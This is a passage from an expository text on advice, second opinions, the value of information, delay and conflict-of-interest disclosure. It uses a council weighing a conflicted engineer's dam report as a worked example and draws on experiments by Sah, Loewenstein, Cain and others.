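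These second advisers could study the grid for as long as they liked but did not know the answer, so they couldn't easily expose a lie. In the third experiment, with 215 pairs, Sah and Loewenstein varied both the quality and the price of the second opinion. An expert second adviser knew the exact answer, and a poor one saw the grid for only ten seconds. First advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was both expert and cheap. Every advisee in this experiment could buy a second opinion, so the experiment does not directly show that advisers are more honest when a good second opinion is available than when none is. However, first advisers exaggerated by 70 dots on average, well below the 120 and 112 of advisers who worked alone in the earlier experiments, which suggests that they are.

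The fourth experiment, with 632 pairs, was closer to the engineer's position because no adviser knew the right answer. First advisers could also earn $5 for accurate advice, or $8 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. Some learned that there might be further rounds and that the advisee could switch advisers. A second opinion increased the exaggeration only when there was a single round, but the difference between the two conditions could fairly easily be due to chance.

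Sah and Loewenstein think that a second opinion leads advisers to exaggerate more by giving them an excuse to look after themselves. In the first two experiments, advisers who knew that the advisee would get a second opinion were more willing to admit that they had tried to maximise their own earnings. In the second, they also considered exaggeration less unethical. Another possible explanation is that advisers expect the advisee to give their figure less weight and inflate it to compensate, as the shareholder did when the council began subtracting 10 from her seepage figures. Sah and Loewenstein doubt this because, in the third experiment, advisers exaggerated most when the second opinion was poor and expensive, and so least likely to influence anybody.

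Advisees with access to a second opinion were considerably more likely to be accurate in the first, second and fourth experiments, even when it made the first adviser more biased. But in the second experiment, those who spent $2 on a second opinion ended up with no more money on average than those who didn't. In the third, buyers of a cheap expert opinion finished with $4.66 on average, compared with $2.17 for those who declined it. Buyers of an expensive, low-quality opinion were no more accurate than those who declined it, and finished with $0.50 on average, compared with $3.43.

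Advisees also still gave the first adviser's advice some weight, although they knew the adviser earned more by misleading them. The exceptions were mainly advisees who had bought the cheap expert opinion. They seem to have ignored the first adviser almost completely.

The council shouldn't expect effects of the same size, because an engineer who sincerely misreads her cores isn't lying about a number she knows. Based on these results, though, a vague remark that the council "may get another opinion" could make the shareholder's report worse. It would be safer to tell her before she starts that a second, well-qualified engineer will definitely inspect the same dam and that the council will compare the two reports.

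### Second opinions in medicine and in markets

Medicine has the most experience with second opinions, but much of the evidence is hard to interpret. In a 2017 paper, Monica Van Such and colleagues studied 286 patients referred by primary care practitioners to the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The clinic's final diagnosis matched the original in 12 per cent of cases, refined it in 66 per cent, and was distinctly different in 21 per cent.

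Doctors tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so these cases were probably much harder than usual, and the result doesn't mean that a fifth of all diagnoses are wrong. Joseph Kronz and colleagues (1999) studied Johns Hopkins, a hospital where pathologists re-examined the tissue samples of every patient sent there for treatment, whether or not anyone had doubts. In 1.4 per cent of 6,171 cases, the diagnosis changed in a way that substantially altered the treatment or the outlook. Reading a tissue sample is a narrower task than explaining a patient's symptoms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the referral of harder cases probably explains part of the gap.

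Differences in which patients seek second opinions may also help explain why results vary so much. Velma Payne and colleagues reported in a 2014 review that between 10 and 62 per cent of the second opinions patients sought themselves led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. These patients may have unusual illnesses or good reasons to distrust their doctor.

A changed diagnosis is not necessarily a better one, either. If two engineers are each right nine times in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18 dams in 100, and the second engineer will be wrong in half of those cases. The Mayo specialists may well have been right in more than half of their disagreements with the first doctors, since they had more time, further tests and the first doctor's notes. The study therefore measured the value of additional evidence and expertise as well as that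 of a separate judgement. To isolate the value of a separate judgement, researchers would need to assign second opinions at random and follow the patients long enough to find out who was right.

In markets for repairs and treatments, a second opinion can also discourage sellers from overselling, because a customer who gets a better offer will go elsewhere. Wanda Mimra, Alexander Rasch and Christian Waibel (2016) set up a laboratory market in which experts could sell customers a more expensive treatment than they needed. The experts did so less often when customers could pay for a second opinion. The advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's first two experiments had no customer to lose, so those results don't contradict this one. It fits better with their fourth experiment, in which the advisee could go to someone else in the next round.

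However, customers have to be willing to consult another adviser. Sah and Loewenstein cite a study of dental care by Schwartz, Luce and Ariely (2011), in which the longer patients had stayed with one dentist, the more likely they were to get a costlier treatment than they needed. People who have long relied on the same adviser may be especially reluctant to ask for a second opinion, even when they need it most.

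### Commissioning a second opinion

The council should choose the second engineer itself. It could list several qualified engineers from outside the region, preferably with different training from the shareholder's, and pick one at random. This would prevent the shareholder from steering the choice, and it would also restrain the council, which would rather not spend £10 million. If the council kept asking until an engineer said "leave it", it would have a 27 per cent chance of getting that answer about an unsafe dam within three tries, even if each engineer was honest and right nine times in ten. It should decide in advance how many opinions to buy, and count all of them.

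The council should also pay the engineer itself, with a fixed fee whatever his verdict, and bar him from any work on the dam. A fixed fee did not keep the forensic experts neutral, so the council could also ask a dam safety regulator to hire him on its behalf, and avoid telling him which answer it wants.

The second adviser should inspect the dam before he reads the shareholder's conclusions. Sah and Loewenstein, drawing on earlier work by Hyman, say that a second adviser should not know the first opinion and should not want to compete with the first adviser or befriend them. The council could give him the construction drawings, the gauge readings and the complete test log, but withhold the shareholder's report and any letter that reveals what she recommended.

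The cores he should examine depend on what the council suspects. If it thinks the shareholder may have drilled only in wet places, he needs to choose new sites. If it thinks she may have misread good samples, he can examine those same samples without seeing her labels or notes. This costs less than drilling at new sites and makes any disagreement easier to explain. He could do both if there is enough money.

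After the second expert has given the council a signed verdict on the dam, he should read the first expert's report and respond to it in writing. He may find that she noticed a crack he missed, or that her case depends on a calculation he can show is wrong. The council would then have both a judgement she could not have influenced and a criticism of her reasoning from someone able to follow it. If he changes his mind, he should explain which fact or argument changed it, so that the council can tell whether he learned something about the dam or only deferred to a colleague.

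## When to postpone a decision for more opinions

While a council waits for a second inspection of a dam, the dam keeps ageing. Whether the council should wait depends on how much the new report is likely to improve the decision and what may go wrong in the meantime.

### Suspending belief and postponing action

A councillor who has read the shareholder's report may reasonably say that he doesn't know whether the dam is unsafe. At a credence of 0.30, he has no good grounds for believing either answer. He can suspend belief for as long as the evidence stays mixed, since being undecided does not by itself harm the town.

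If the council defers the decision for a year, the old dam will hold back the water for that year, just as it would if the council had voted to keep it. The same houses will face the same risk, even though deferring sounds more cautious. The council should therefore work out the expected cost of deferring, as it would for any other option.

A council can also act without knowing whether the dam is unsafe, for example by lowering the reservoir tonight. Ignorance is a reason to look for evidence, but it isn't by itself a reason to leave things as they are.

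### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose the price of a new dam has risen to £40 million and a failure would cost £100 million. Replacing the old dam is then worth the money if the council's credence that it is unsafe is above 40/100, or 0.4.

The council has discounted the shareholder's advice to replace the dam because of her shares, and its credence is now 0.30 (0.302 before rounding). If it had to decide now, it would keep the dam, at an expected cost of £30.2 million. Suppose it can first hear from a second engineer who has no stake, is right nine times in ten, and makes mistakes unrelated to the shareholder's.

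- He says "replace" with probability 0.34. The council's credence rises to 0.80, and it pays £40 million for a new dam.
- He says "leave it" with probability 0.66. The credence falls to 0.05, and the council keeps the dam at an expected cost of £4.6 million.

The average cost is £16.7 million, £13.5 million less than the cost of deciding now. This difference is the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decision-maker gathers more evidence first. The council can calculate it before hiring anyone. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer popularised such calculations in the 1960s.

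If the author of the first report had owned no shares, the council's credence would be 0.69 and it would replace the dam at once for £40 million. A second engineer would say "leave it" with probability 0.35. That would lower the credence to 0.20, and the council would keep the dam at an expected cost of £20 million. The average cost with his opinion is £33.1 million instead of £40 million, so the opinion is worth £6.9 million. Both values are before his fee.

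The second engineer has about a one in three chance of changing the council's decision, whether or not the first engineer owned shares. His opinion is worth twice as much after the shareholder's report because the mistake he would correct is more expensive. He saves the council about £40 million on average when he persuades it to replace a dam it was going to keep, and £20 million when he persuades it to keep one it was going to replace.

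The same method gives the most the council should spend on any inspection of the dam, which is the value of an infallible engineer's opinion. That opinion would be worth £18.1 million after the shareholder's report and £12.3 million after the neutral one.

### Opinions that cannot change the decision

An opinion has no value to the council if the council would make the same choice whatever the adviser said. The table shows the value of consulting each of several possible second advisers after the shareholder has advised "replace".

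| Second adviser | Credence if he says "replace" | Credence if he says "leave it" | Value before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, right nine times in ten | 0.80 | 0.05 | £13.5 million |
| Same shares, which sway the two engineers on different dams | 0.43 | 0.05 | £1.8 million |
| Same shares, which sway both engineers or neither | 0.31 | 0.20 | £0 |
| No stake, right six times in ten | 0.39 | 0.22 | £0 |

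The engineer in the bottom row would give the council some information, but not enough to change its decision. If he recommended replacing the dam, the council's credence would rise only from 0.30 to 0.39, and it would still keep the dam. It should therefore not pay for his opinion or wait for it.

Even an engineer who is right nine times in ten can change this decision only if the council's credence is between about 0.07 and 0.86 when he reports.

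The value of the second engineer's opinion also depends on how likely the shareholder was to say "replace" regardless. Judging from her record, that probability is between 0.17 and 0.70. Without a second opinion, the council should replace the dam if the probability is at the low end of that range and keep it if it is at the high end, so it can't be confident which to do. But the second opinion is worth more than £10 million across the whole range, so the council can be confident that it should ask for one.

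The statistician I. J. Good published a general argument in 1967 that free evidence is always worth having, or at least never harmful. The council could resolve today to keep the dam whatever the second engineer says, and its expected cost would be the same as if it had never asked him. If it waits to choose until it has heard him, it can still keep the dam every time, so it can't do worse on average. It does better if some verdict would make another choice preferable. In symbols, where *e* stands for each verdict he might give and *a* for each choice open to the council:

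Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of E(value of *a* | *e*) ≥ max over *a* of E(value of *a*)

On the left, the council picks the best choice for each verdict and averages the results. On the right, it makes one choice for all of them.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, and notes that Frank Ramsey had also written it down but left it unpublished. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks their main contribution was to define the value of evidence in terms of the choices it leads people to make.

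The argument assumes that the evidence is free, that the council updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the option with the best expected result, and that asking for an opinion does not change the facts in question. It also assumes that the council may ignore the answer. If the council promised to follow the engineer who is right six times in ten, its expected cost would rise from £30.2 million to £30.5 million, even if he charged nothing.

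*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a similar result for people who can give only a range of probabilities and judge each choice by its worst expected result within that range. Free evidence cannot hurt them if they are allowed to ignore it, but it can if they have to act on it. A council should therefore be wary of agreeing to binding arbitration by a single expert, even a neutral one.

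### How long the council can afford to wait

Let *F* be the probability that an unsafe dam fails during the wait. An unsafe dam that the town never replaces is certain to fail eventually. If *p* is the council's credence that the dam is unsafe, the expected cost of waiting for the second engineer and following his advice, in millions of pounds, is:

*p* × [100*F* + 46(1 − *F*)] + 4(1 − *p*)

The 46 is the average cost, in £ million, of an unsafe dam that survives the wait. The engineer condemns nine in ten of these, at £40 million each, and wrongly passes the other one in ten, at £100 million each. The 4 is the average cost of a safe dam, since he condemns one in ten of those, also at £40 million each.

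| | After the shareholder's "replace" | After a neutral engineer's "replace" |
|---|---|---|
| Council's credence | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Best choice without waiting | Keep, £30.2 million | Replace, £40 million |
| Cost of waiting if *F* = 0 | £16.7 million | £33.1 million |
| Cost of waiting if *F* = 0.05 | £17.5 million | £34.9 million |
| Cost of waiting if *F* = 0.20 | £19.9 million | £40.6 million |
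| Waiting pays up to | *F* = 0.83 | *F* = 0.19 |

If an unsafe dam is equally likely to fail at any time in the next ten years, *F* rises by 0.1 a year. The council could then justify waiting a little over eight years for a second opinion on the shareholder's report, but less than two years for one on the neutral engineer's report. These are break-even points, and every month of delay makes the second opinion less valuable, so a wait of six months is better than either limit. The risk may also vary over the year. If most old dams fail in floods, waiting three months that include the flood season could be more dangerous than waiting nine that don't.

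The engineer's shares make a longer wait acceptable because they change what the council would do if it didn't wait. With only the shareholder's report, it would keep the dam, and an unsafe dam would eventually fail. Deciding at once would therefore not have avoided the loss from a failure during the wait. The neutral engineer's report, however, is strong enough to justify replacing the dam now, so if the council waits and the dam fails, the town loses £100 million when it could have spent £40 million. The neutral report also raises the probability that the dam is unsafe, which makes any given wait more dangerous.

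A stake can also remove the reason to wait for a second opinion. If a new dam cost £85 million, the council would need a credence above 0.85 to justify replacing the old one. If the first engineer had no stake, a second recommendation to replace it would raise the council's credence to 0.95, so the council should be willing to wait for one. After the shareholder's report, a second recommendation to replace it would raise the credence only to 0.80. The council would keep the dam whatever the second engineer recommended, so it would have no reason to wait.

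The shares also make no difference if the shareholder says "leave it". The council's credence then falls to 0.03, as it would if she had no stake, and a second engineer's "replace" would bring it back only to 0.20. If a new dam cost only £10 million, the council should replace the old one at once if either engineer recommended it. It could still justify waiting for a check on the shareholder, but only if *F* were no more than 0.15, because each month of delay would now put off a replacement it had good reason to make.

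### What waiting costs cancer patients

Nobody can look up *F* for a particular dam, but in medicine, where many patients face the same delay, researchers have tried to measure how much harm it does. *Mortality due to cancer treatment delay* (Hanna, King and colleagues, 2020) combined 34 studies covering 1,272,681 patients with seven kinds of cancer. For the operations it could assess, each four weeks of delay was associated with a 6 to 8 per cent higher death rate.

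For breast cancer surgery, the relative increase in the risk of death was 8 per cent for a four-week delay, which compounds to 17 per cent for eight weeks and 26 per cent for twelve. If 12 in every 100 patients would die without any delay, the figure Hanna and colleagues used in their projections, about 13 would die after a four-week delay and 15 after twelve weeks. A second opinion that delayed surgery by four weeks would therefore have to save about one life per 100 patients, or prevent comparable harm, to be worth the wait.

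All 34 studies were observational, since no one could ethically assign cancer patients to a delay at random. Patients who waited longer may have been frailer to begin with, and frailty may have caused some of their deaths, which would make delay look more harmful than it is. Other biases could make delay look less harmful. Doctors often treat the most urgent cases first, so the patients with the shortest waits may include many of those most likely to die. Patients also have to survive a long wait to be counted as having had one, so those with long waits may have had slower-growing tumours.

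The harm from waiting also varies from one treatment to another. Hanna and colleagues found no clear effect of delaying radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery. Newer reviews differ even more widely. *Quantifying the impact of treatment delays on breast cancer survival outcomes* found a death rate 39 per cent higher after a twelve-week delay in treatment, while *No detectable impact of short-term treatment delays on lung cancer survival* found a difference of only 1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher. In both reviews, the results of the underlying studies varied far more than chance would explain. The lung cancer finding does not establish that patients can safely wait three months, because a real effect could have been hidden if doctors treated the sickest patients soonest.

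Hanna and colleagues recommend their figures for planning health services and warn against using them to predict one patient's outcome. They think second opinions could lead to better care where doctors' practices vary. They object mainly to delays that serve no medical purpose, such as waiting for an operating slot. A patient already waiting for a slot can often get a second opinion without adding to the delay. Similarly, the council could send the second engineer to the dam while it waits for builders' quotes.

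### Asking one engineer at a time

If one more opinion is worth having, two or three might be better. The US Navy faced a similar question during the Second World War, when it compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard method was to fix the number of firings in advance, at 1,000 for example. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer would often see which design was better long before the end. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not find a better rule, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

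Wald's solution, sequential testing, allows three choices after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or observe again. In the version Coleman describes, the decision-maker sets two thresholds for their credence and keeps gathering evidence as long as their credence stays between them.

Suppose that each further opinion on the dam costs the town £2 million, including the fee and the risk from delay. The engineers have no stake in the decision, each is right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. One "replace" and one "leave it" cancel out, so the council only has to track which verdict is ahead.

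| Verdicts from the neutral engineers | Council's credence | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave it" ahead by one | 0.05 | Keep the dam |
| Level, or none yet | 0.30 | Ask another engineer |
| "Replace" ahead by one | 0.80 | Ask another engineer |
| "Replace" ahead by two | 0.97 | Replace the dam |

This rule has an expected cost of £17.3 million, including fees, and the council consults about 1.5 engineers on average. Consulting exactly one would cost £18.7 million, and hiring three at the start would cost £19.4 million, because the third opinion is often unnecessary. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) extended the approach to choices among several actions.

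The thresholds depend on the price of an opinion. If each one cost £5 million, the council should stop after the first, whatever the verdict. If each cost £1 million, it should seek another even after a single "leave it" had lowered its credence to 0.05. One more opinion could not change the decision at that point, but two consecutive "replace" verdicts could, and the chance of getting them is worth the price. So the council should reject an opinion as useless only if it could not change the decision even when combined with later ones.

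A sequential rule differs from shopping for a convenient answer, though the two may look alike because the council stops if the first neutral engineer says "leave it". If the first says "replace" and the second says "leave it", the rule treats the two verdicts as cancelling out and the council has to ask again, whereas a council looking for an excuse would stop there and keep the dam.

Consulting engineers one at a time takes longer than consulting them together. If the danger from delay were much greater than the fees, the council should send three engineers in the same week. If the engineers tend to make the same mistakes, each new verdict changes the council's credence less than the table suggests, so the council should stop consulting them sooner.

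### Choices that cannot be undone

The town can keep the dam now and still replace it next year, but it cannot recover the £40 million after replacing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this asymmetry in decisions about wild land, which a government can preserve now and develop later but can seldom restore after building on it.

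Suppose that developing a valley is worth 10, and that preserving it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so development looks slightly better. But if the government will learn the true value next year, it can wait and then develop the valley only if preservation proves worthless. That plan is worth 14 on average, minus whatever is lost by waiting a year. Economists call the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher derived it for a decision-maker who cares only about averages, so it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

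This argument favours whatever keeps the most valuable options open. Sometimes that means acting early, so it is not a general argument for waiting, though it is sometimes taken as one. Delay can also have permanent results. The failure of a dam is at least as hard to undo as the building of one, and a government that puts off controlling pollution may find that the damage is irreversible by the time it knows how bad it is.

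The council may be able to make its choice easier to reverse. Suppose a neutral engineer has said "replace" and the builder agrees to a contract that the town can cancel for £3 million during the first six months. The council signs, hears from a second engineer within that time, and cancels if he says "leave it". The council's expected cost is £34.1 million, compared with £40 million under a contract it can't cancel. If the dam is unsafe, the new one will be ready just as soon.

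### Advisers who profit from delay

Unlike the shareholder, who gains if the council acts, other advisers gain if it waits. For example, the company that maintains the old dam earns a fee for every year the dam stays up, and an engineer who charges by the day earns more if he recommends further study.

The tobacco industry promoted doubt on a large scale to delay decisions about smoking. In January 1954, American cigarette companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers saying that the research linking smoking to lung cancer was not regarded as conclusive, and promising to pay for more research. In 1969, an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal document that "Doubt is our product". The companies could keep selling cigarettes without convincing anybody they were safe, as long as smokers and governments thought they should wait for more certainty.

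An adviser who wants delay can therefore try to raise the credence the council thinks it needs before acting, without changing the credence it already has. The maintenance company's engineer might truthfully say that the cause of the seepage is still uncertain. The council should ask him what result would change the decision and how soon he could get it. If its credence is already 0.69 and it needs only 0.4, the remaining uncertainty is no reason to wait unless a particular test might bring the credence below 0.4. Similarly, a smoker who would quit at a credence of 0.2 that smoking causes cancer had no reason to wait for proof.

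Such an adviser may also produce real evidence, but only a little at a time. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, modelled a decision-maker who can take an irreversible step at any time and an adviser who wants her to take it later. The adviser chooses which tests to run and when, but cannot hide the results. If he wants a much longer delay than she does, he "pipets" information, releasing just enough to stop her whenever she is about to act.

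For example, suppose a neutral engineer has said "replace", and the council is about to sign the replacement contract with a credence of 0.69 that the dam is unsafe. The maintenance company offers a free test that a safe dam always passes and an unsafe dam fails about 70 per cent of the time. If the dam fails the test, the council replaces it. If it passes, the credence drops to 0.40, where replacing and keeping the dam have the same expected cost, so the council may as well put off the decision. The council's expected cost is £40 million whatever the result, the same as without the test. The test therefore has no value to the town, but it halves the chance of immediate replacement, and it seems fair because a safe dam never fails it.

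Orlov and colleagues apply their model to drug recalls. A manufacturer wants to keep its drug on the market longer than the regulator would like, so it starts with noisy trials that have little chance of revealing harm. If evidence of harm accumulates anyway, the manufacturer eventually runs a decisive trial and voluntarily withdraws the drug if the result confirms the problem. They support this with anecdotes about actual recalls, which are weaker evidence than a systematic comparison.

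The decision-maker does benefit when the adviser wants only a slightly longer delay. The adviser can then credibly promise to reveal everything later, because by that time they will agree about what to do. If he wants a much longer delay, the promise isn't credible in this model unless something binds him to it, such as handing the trials to an outside laboratory. The council shouldn't rely on the adviser's inability to bind himself, however. In the model of *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024), a persuader who likes delay does just as well without the power to commit to future tests, though merely recommending more waiting may not be enough.

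Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, found that even an adviser whose claims nobody can check may give honest advice about timing, but give it late. In one of their examples, a local manager knows when a failing factory should close but wants it to stay open longer. He keeps saying "not yet" until the date he prefers, and then says "now". His employer realises that she should have closed the factory earlier, but she can't go back, so her best option is to close it at once.

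A simple version of their model shows how long to wait for advice. Suppose the best time to replace the dam is equally likely to be any time in the next ten years. The maintenance engineer knows the best date but wants the work done two years after it. If the council ignored him, it would choose year five and could be wrong by up to five years. If it waits for him to say "now", it will be two years late. If he has still said nothing by year eight, the best date must lie between year six and year ten. The middle of that range is year eight, so the council should stop waiting and replace the dam. The average squared error under this plan is 2.9, compared with 8.3 if the council ignores him. If he wanted a delay of five years or more, his advice would be useless, and the council should replace the dam in year five without listening to him.

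In both models, advisers who want early action behave differently from those who want delay. The shareholder has a reason to overstate the urgency because the council can still wait when she says "now". Grenadier and colleagues found that such an adviser can convey only part of what she knows. But in Orlov and colleagues' model, where the evidence is checkable, an adviser who wants early action discloses everything immediately, because the decision-maker would otherwise wait for the rest. The council can therefore use delay to get evidence from the shareholder, but not from the maintenance company, which is happy to wait.

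The councillors may also benefit from delay. If they defer the decision until after the next election, someone else will have to raise the £40 million. They would be wise to limit their own freedom to delay as well as their advisers' influence.

### Setting limits on the wait

The council should first look for a temporary measure that it can reverse. Suppose a neutral engineer has said "replace", and an unsafe dam has a 0.25 chance of failing before a second opinion arrives. Waiting would have an expected cost of £42.4 million, compared with £40 million for replacing the dam now, so the council should replace it. But suppose the council can reduce that chance to 0.05 by lowering the reservoir while it waits, at a cost of £1.5 million in lost water. The expected cost of waiting, including the lost water, would then be £36.4 million, which is less than the cost of replacing the dam now. If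 the second engineer finds nothing wrong, the council can let the reservoir refill.

The council should also set a deadline based on the risk during the wait, not on how long a perfect investigation would take. If it can't lower the reservoir, it might allow six months and ask the engineer for his best answer by then. If he needs a laboratory result that takes a year, he can say how much it might change his opinion, and the council can decide whether that justifies the longer wait.

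If the council sets a deadline, it should also set a default for what it will do if no report arrives. Without a default, a missed deadline leaves the old dam in place, which is what the maintenance company wants. If that company controls access to the site or the gauge records, a default of replacing the dam gives it a strong reason to cooperate. The same default would be a mistake if the shareholder could delay the inspection, because she would gain by doing so. The council should choose the default that hurts whoever can cause the delay, provided the council could accept the result. At a credence of 0.30, replacing the dam by default would cost about £10 million more on average than keeping it, so the council should threaten to replace it only if it expects the threat to get the report delivered.

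Finally, before the second engineer starts work, each councillor should write down what finding would change their vote. One might write that she will vote for a new dam if the engineer recommends replacing the old one, and another that he will do so only if the cracks go right through the wall. If no finding would change anybody's vote, the council should vote now and save the fee. The written answers also make it harder to delay the vote again once the report arrives. If the engineer finds that a crack does go right through, and the councillor who set that condition now wants one more study, he should have to explain what it could show that would make him change his mind again.

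## Disclosing a stake or excluding the adviser

The council found out about the engineer's shares in time to discount her report. Institutions usually try to deal with such stakes in advance, by making advisers disclose them or by barring advisers who have them. Disclosure is cheaper and much more common. It protects listeners if they respond by discounting the advice by about the right amount and the adviser doesn't change the advice after disclosing. In several experiments, listeners misjudged how much to discount the advice, and advisers changed what they advised.

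### Coins in a jar

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students act as advisers or estimators. The estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and guessed its value. The advisers could examine each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator.

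Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth and less for larger errors, down to nothing above $5. Some advisers earned money on the same scale. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the higher the estimator guessed, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In one condition, estimators read about this conflict in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and could earn a bonus if it was accurate.

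Cain, in a dissertation also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, reports these averages. The jars really held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
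| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators set their estimates about $2.50 further from those suggestions, an increase that was too small to compensate and could have been due to chance. The estimators made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

The result is harder to interpret because people tend to underestimate jars of coins, so an exaggerated suggestion could bring a guess closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, although the individual guesses were further off. Cain and the other researchers therefore also measured errors against the unbiased advisers' private estimates. On that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

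A second experiment in Cain's dissertation avoided the problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could estimate fairly well. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure raised their average exaggeration from about $31,000 to $52,000 above their own private estimates. This time the estimators clearly discounted the advice more, but still too little, and their earnings fell by over a third.

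Advisers who disclose a conflict may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice and want to offset this, as the engineer did with her seepage figures. They may also feel that having warned the listener makes it fair to mislead them, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in follow-up studies. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) reports that advisers in this follow-up work thought biased advice was less wrong when they had disclosed the conflict.

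The listeners' failure is easier to explain, because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's studies, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, but these warnings made no significant difference.

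A disclosure can therefore make a council more sceptical and still leave it worse off. Suppose again that a failure would cost £25 million and a new dam £10 million, so the council should replace the dam if its credence that the dam will fail is above 0.4. If the engineer hides her shares, there is a 0.5 chance that she says "replace" regardless of the dam's condition. The council trusts her completely and follows her advice, and its expected cost is £6.6 million. If she discloses her shares, that chance rises to 0.7, but the council thinks it is only 0.25. When she says "replace", the council's credence that the dam will fail is now 0.42 instead of 0.69, which is still above the threshold, so it builds a new one. The expected cost rises to £7.9 million because she now recommends replacing more sound dams. If the council had ignored her and kept the dam, the expected cost would have been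 £5 million.

### Pressure to agree

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they no longer trust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain offered passers-by in Pittsburgh a choice between two dice lotteries, A and B. In a pre-test, nearly everybody preferred A's prizes. Each chooser saw all the prizes and received a recommendation from a stranger, who in most cases would get a roll of the dice only if the chooser picked B. The chooser then decided in front of the stranger.

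The share of choosers who picked B rose from 42 per cent when the adviser kept quiet about this incentive to 76 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. With more valuable prizes, it rose from 30 to 75 per cent. Choosers who had heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they also felt more uncomfortable about turning it down and more pressure to help the adviser. Both people now knew that one of them would lose a prize, so refusing the advice felt like refusing to do the adviser a favour.

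These choosers gave up small prizes for someone standing next to them, and a council spending £10 million might be less willing to go along with its adviser. But the remedies take little effort. In a further experiment, the share picking B fell from 75 to 53 per cent when choosers learned of the conflict from the experimenters instead of the adviser. Sah and colleagues also found that people felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. The council should therefore hear about the engineer's shares from the town clerk, not from the engineer, and vote after she has left the room.

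### Good advice from a conflicted adviser

In those experiments, most of the conflicted advice was bad. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) examines what happens when it is good. The 374 participants chose between two lotteries with average prizes of $17 and $13. The adviser always recommended the one with the higher average prize, and earned $10 if the participant picked it.

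Disclosing the bonus raised the share of participants who wanted a different adviser next time from 14 to 33 per cent. The share rose even when participants could see every prize and so could tell that the advice was good. Sah and Feiler call this a disclosure penalty, and argue that people think worse of an adviser's character for having the stake. They found that the penalty could shrink if people learned that the adviser had no control over the bonus.

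A client has some reason to want another adviser even when the current one's bonus happens to reward good advice, because the same bonus may later reward bad advice. The participants' choice of lottery is better evidence of harm from disclosure. Among those who could see every prize, 13 per cent picked the worse lottery after a disclosure, compared with 4 per cent without one.

In a later experiment, the adviser's bonus was tied to the worse lottery. When the adviser recommended the better one anyway, disclosure barely changed the share of people who wanted to switch (20 per cent with it, 19 per cent without). Sah and Feiler think that people penalised the adviser for having a stake and credited the adviser for resisting it, and that the two effects cancelled out. A council that reasoned well would give more credit for resisting, because an engineer's advice against their own interest is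 at least as informative as the same advice from an engineer with no stake.

### When disclosure helps

None of these advisers could get rid of their conflict, but Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let some of theirs avoid one. The researchers used the same dot-counting task as in their experiments on second opinions, with advisers who knew the right answer. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the advisee guessed too high. In the second, advisers could choose between earning $5 if the advisee's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

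| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict unavoidable:** average exaggeration (dots) | 29 | 92 |
| Advisees who were accurate | 27% | 13% |
| **Conflict avoidable:** advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration (dots) | 62 | 8 |
| Advisees who were accurate | 14% | 35% |

When advisers could avoid the conflict, disclosure helped because fewer of them accepted it. Those who did still gave biased advice. A third experiment, with 248 advisers, found the same pattern, with disclosure reducing the share who accepted the conflict from 39 to 16 per cent. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, and every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to disclose that. However, refusing cost these advisers a few dollars at most, and an engineer with a large shareholding would find it harder.

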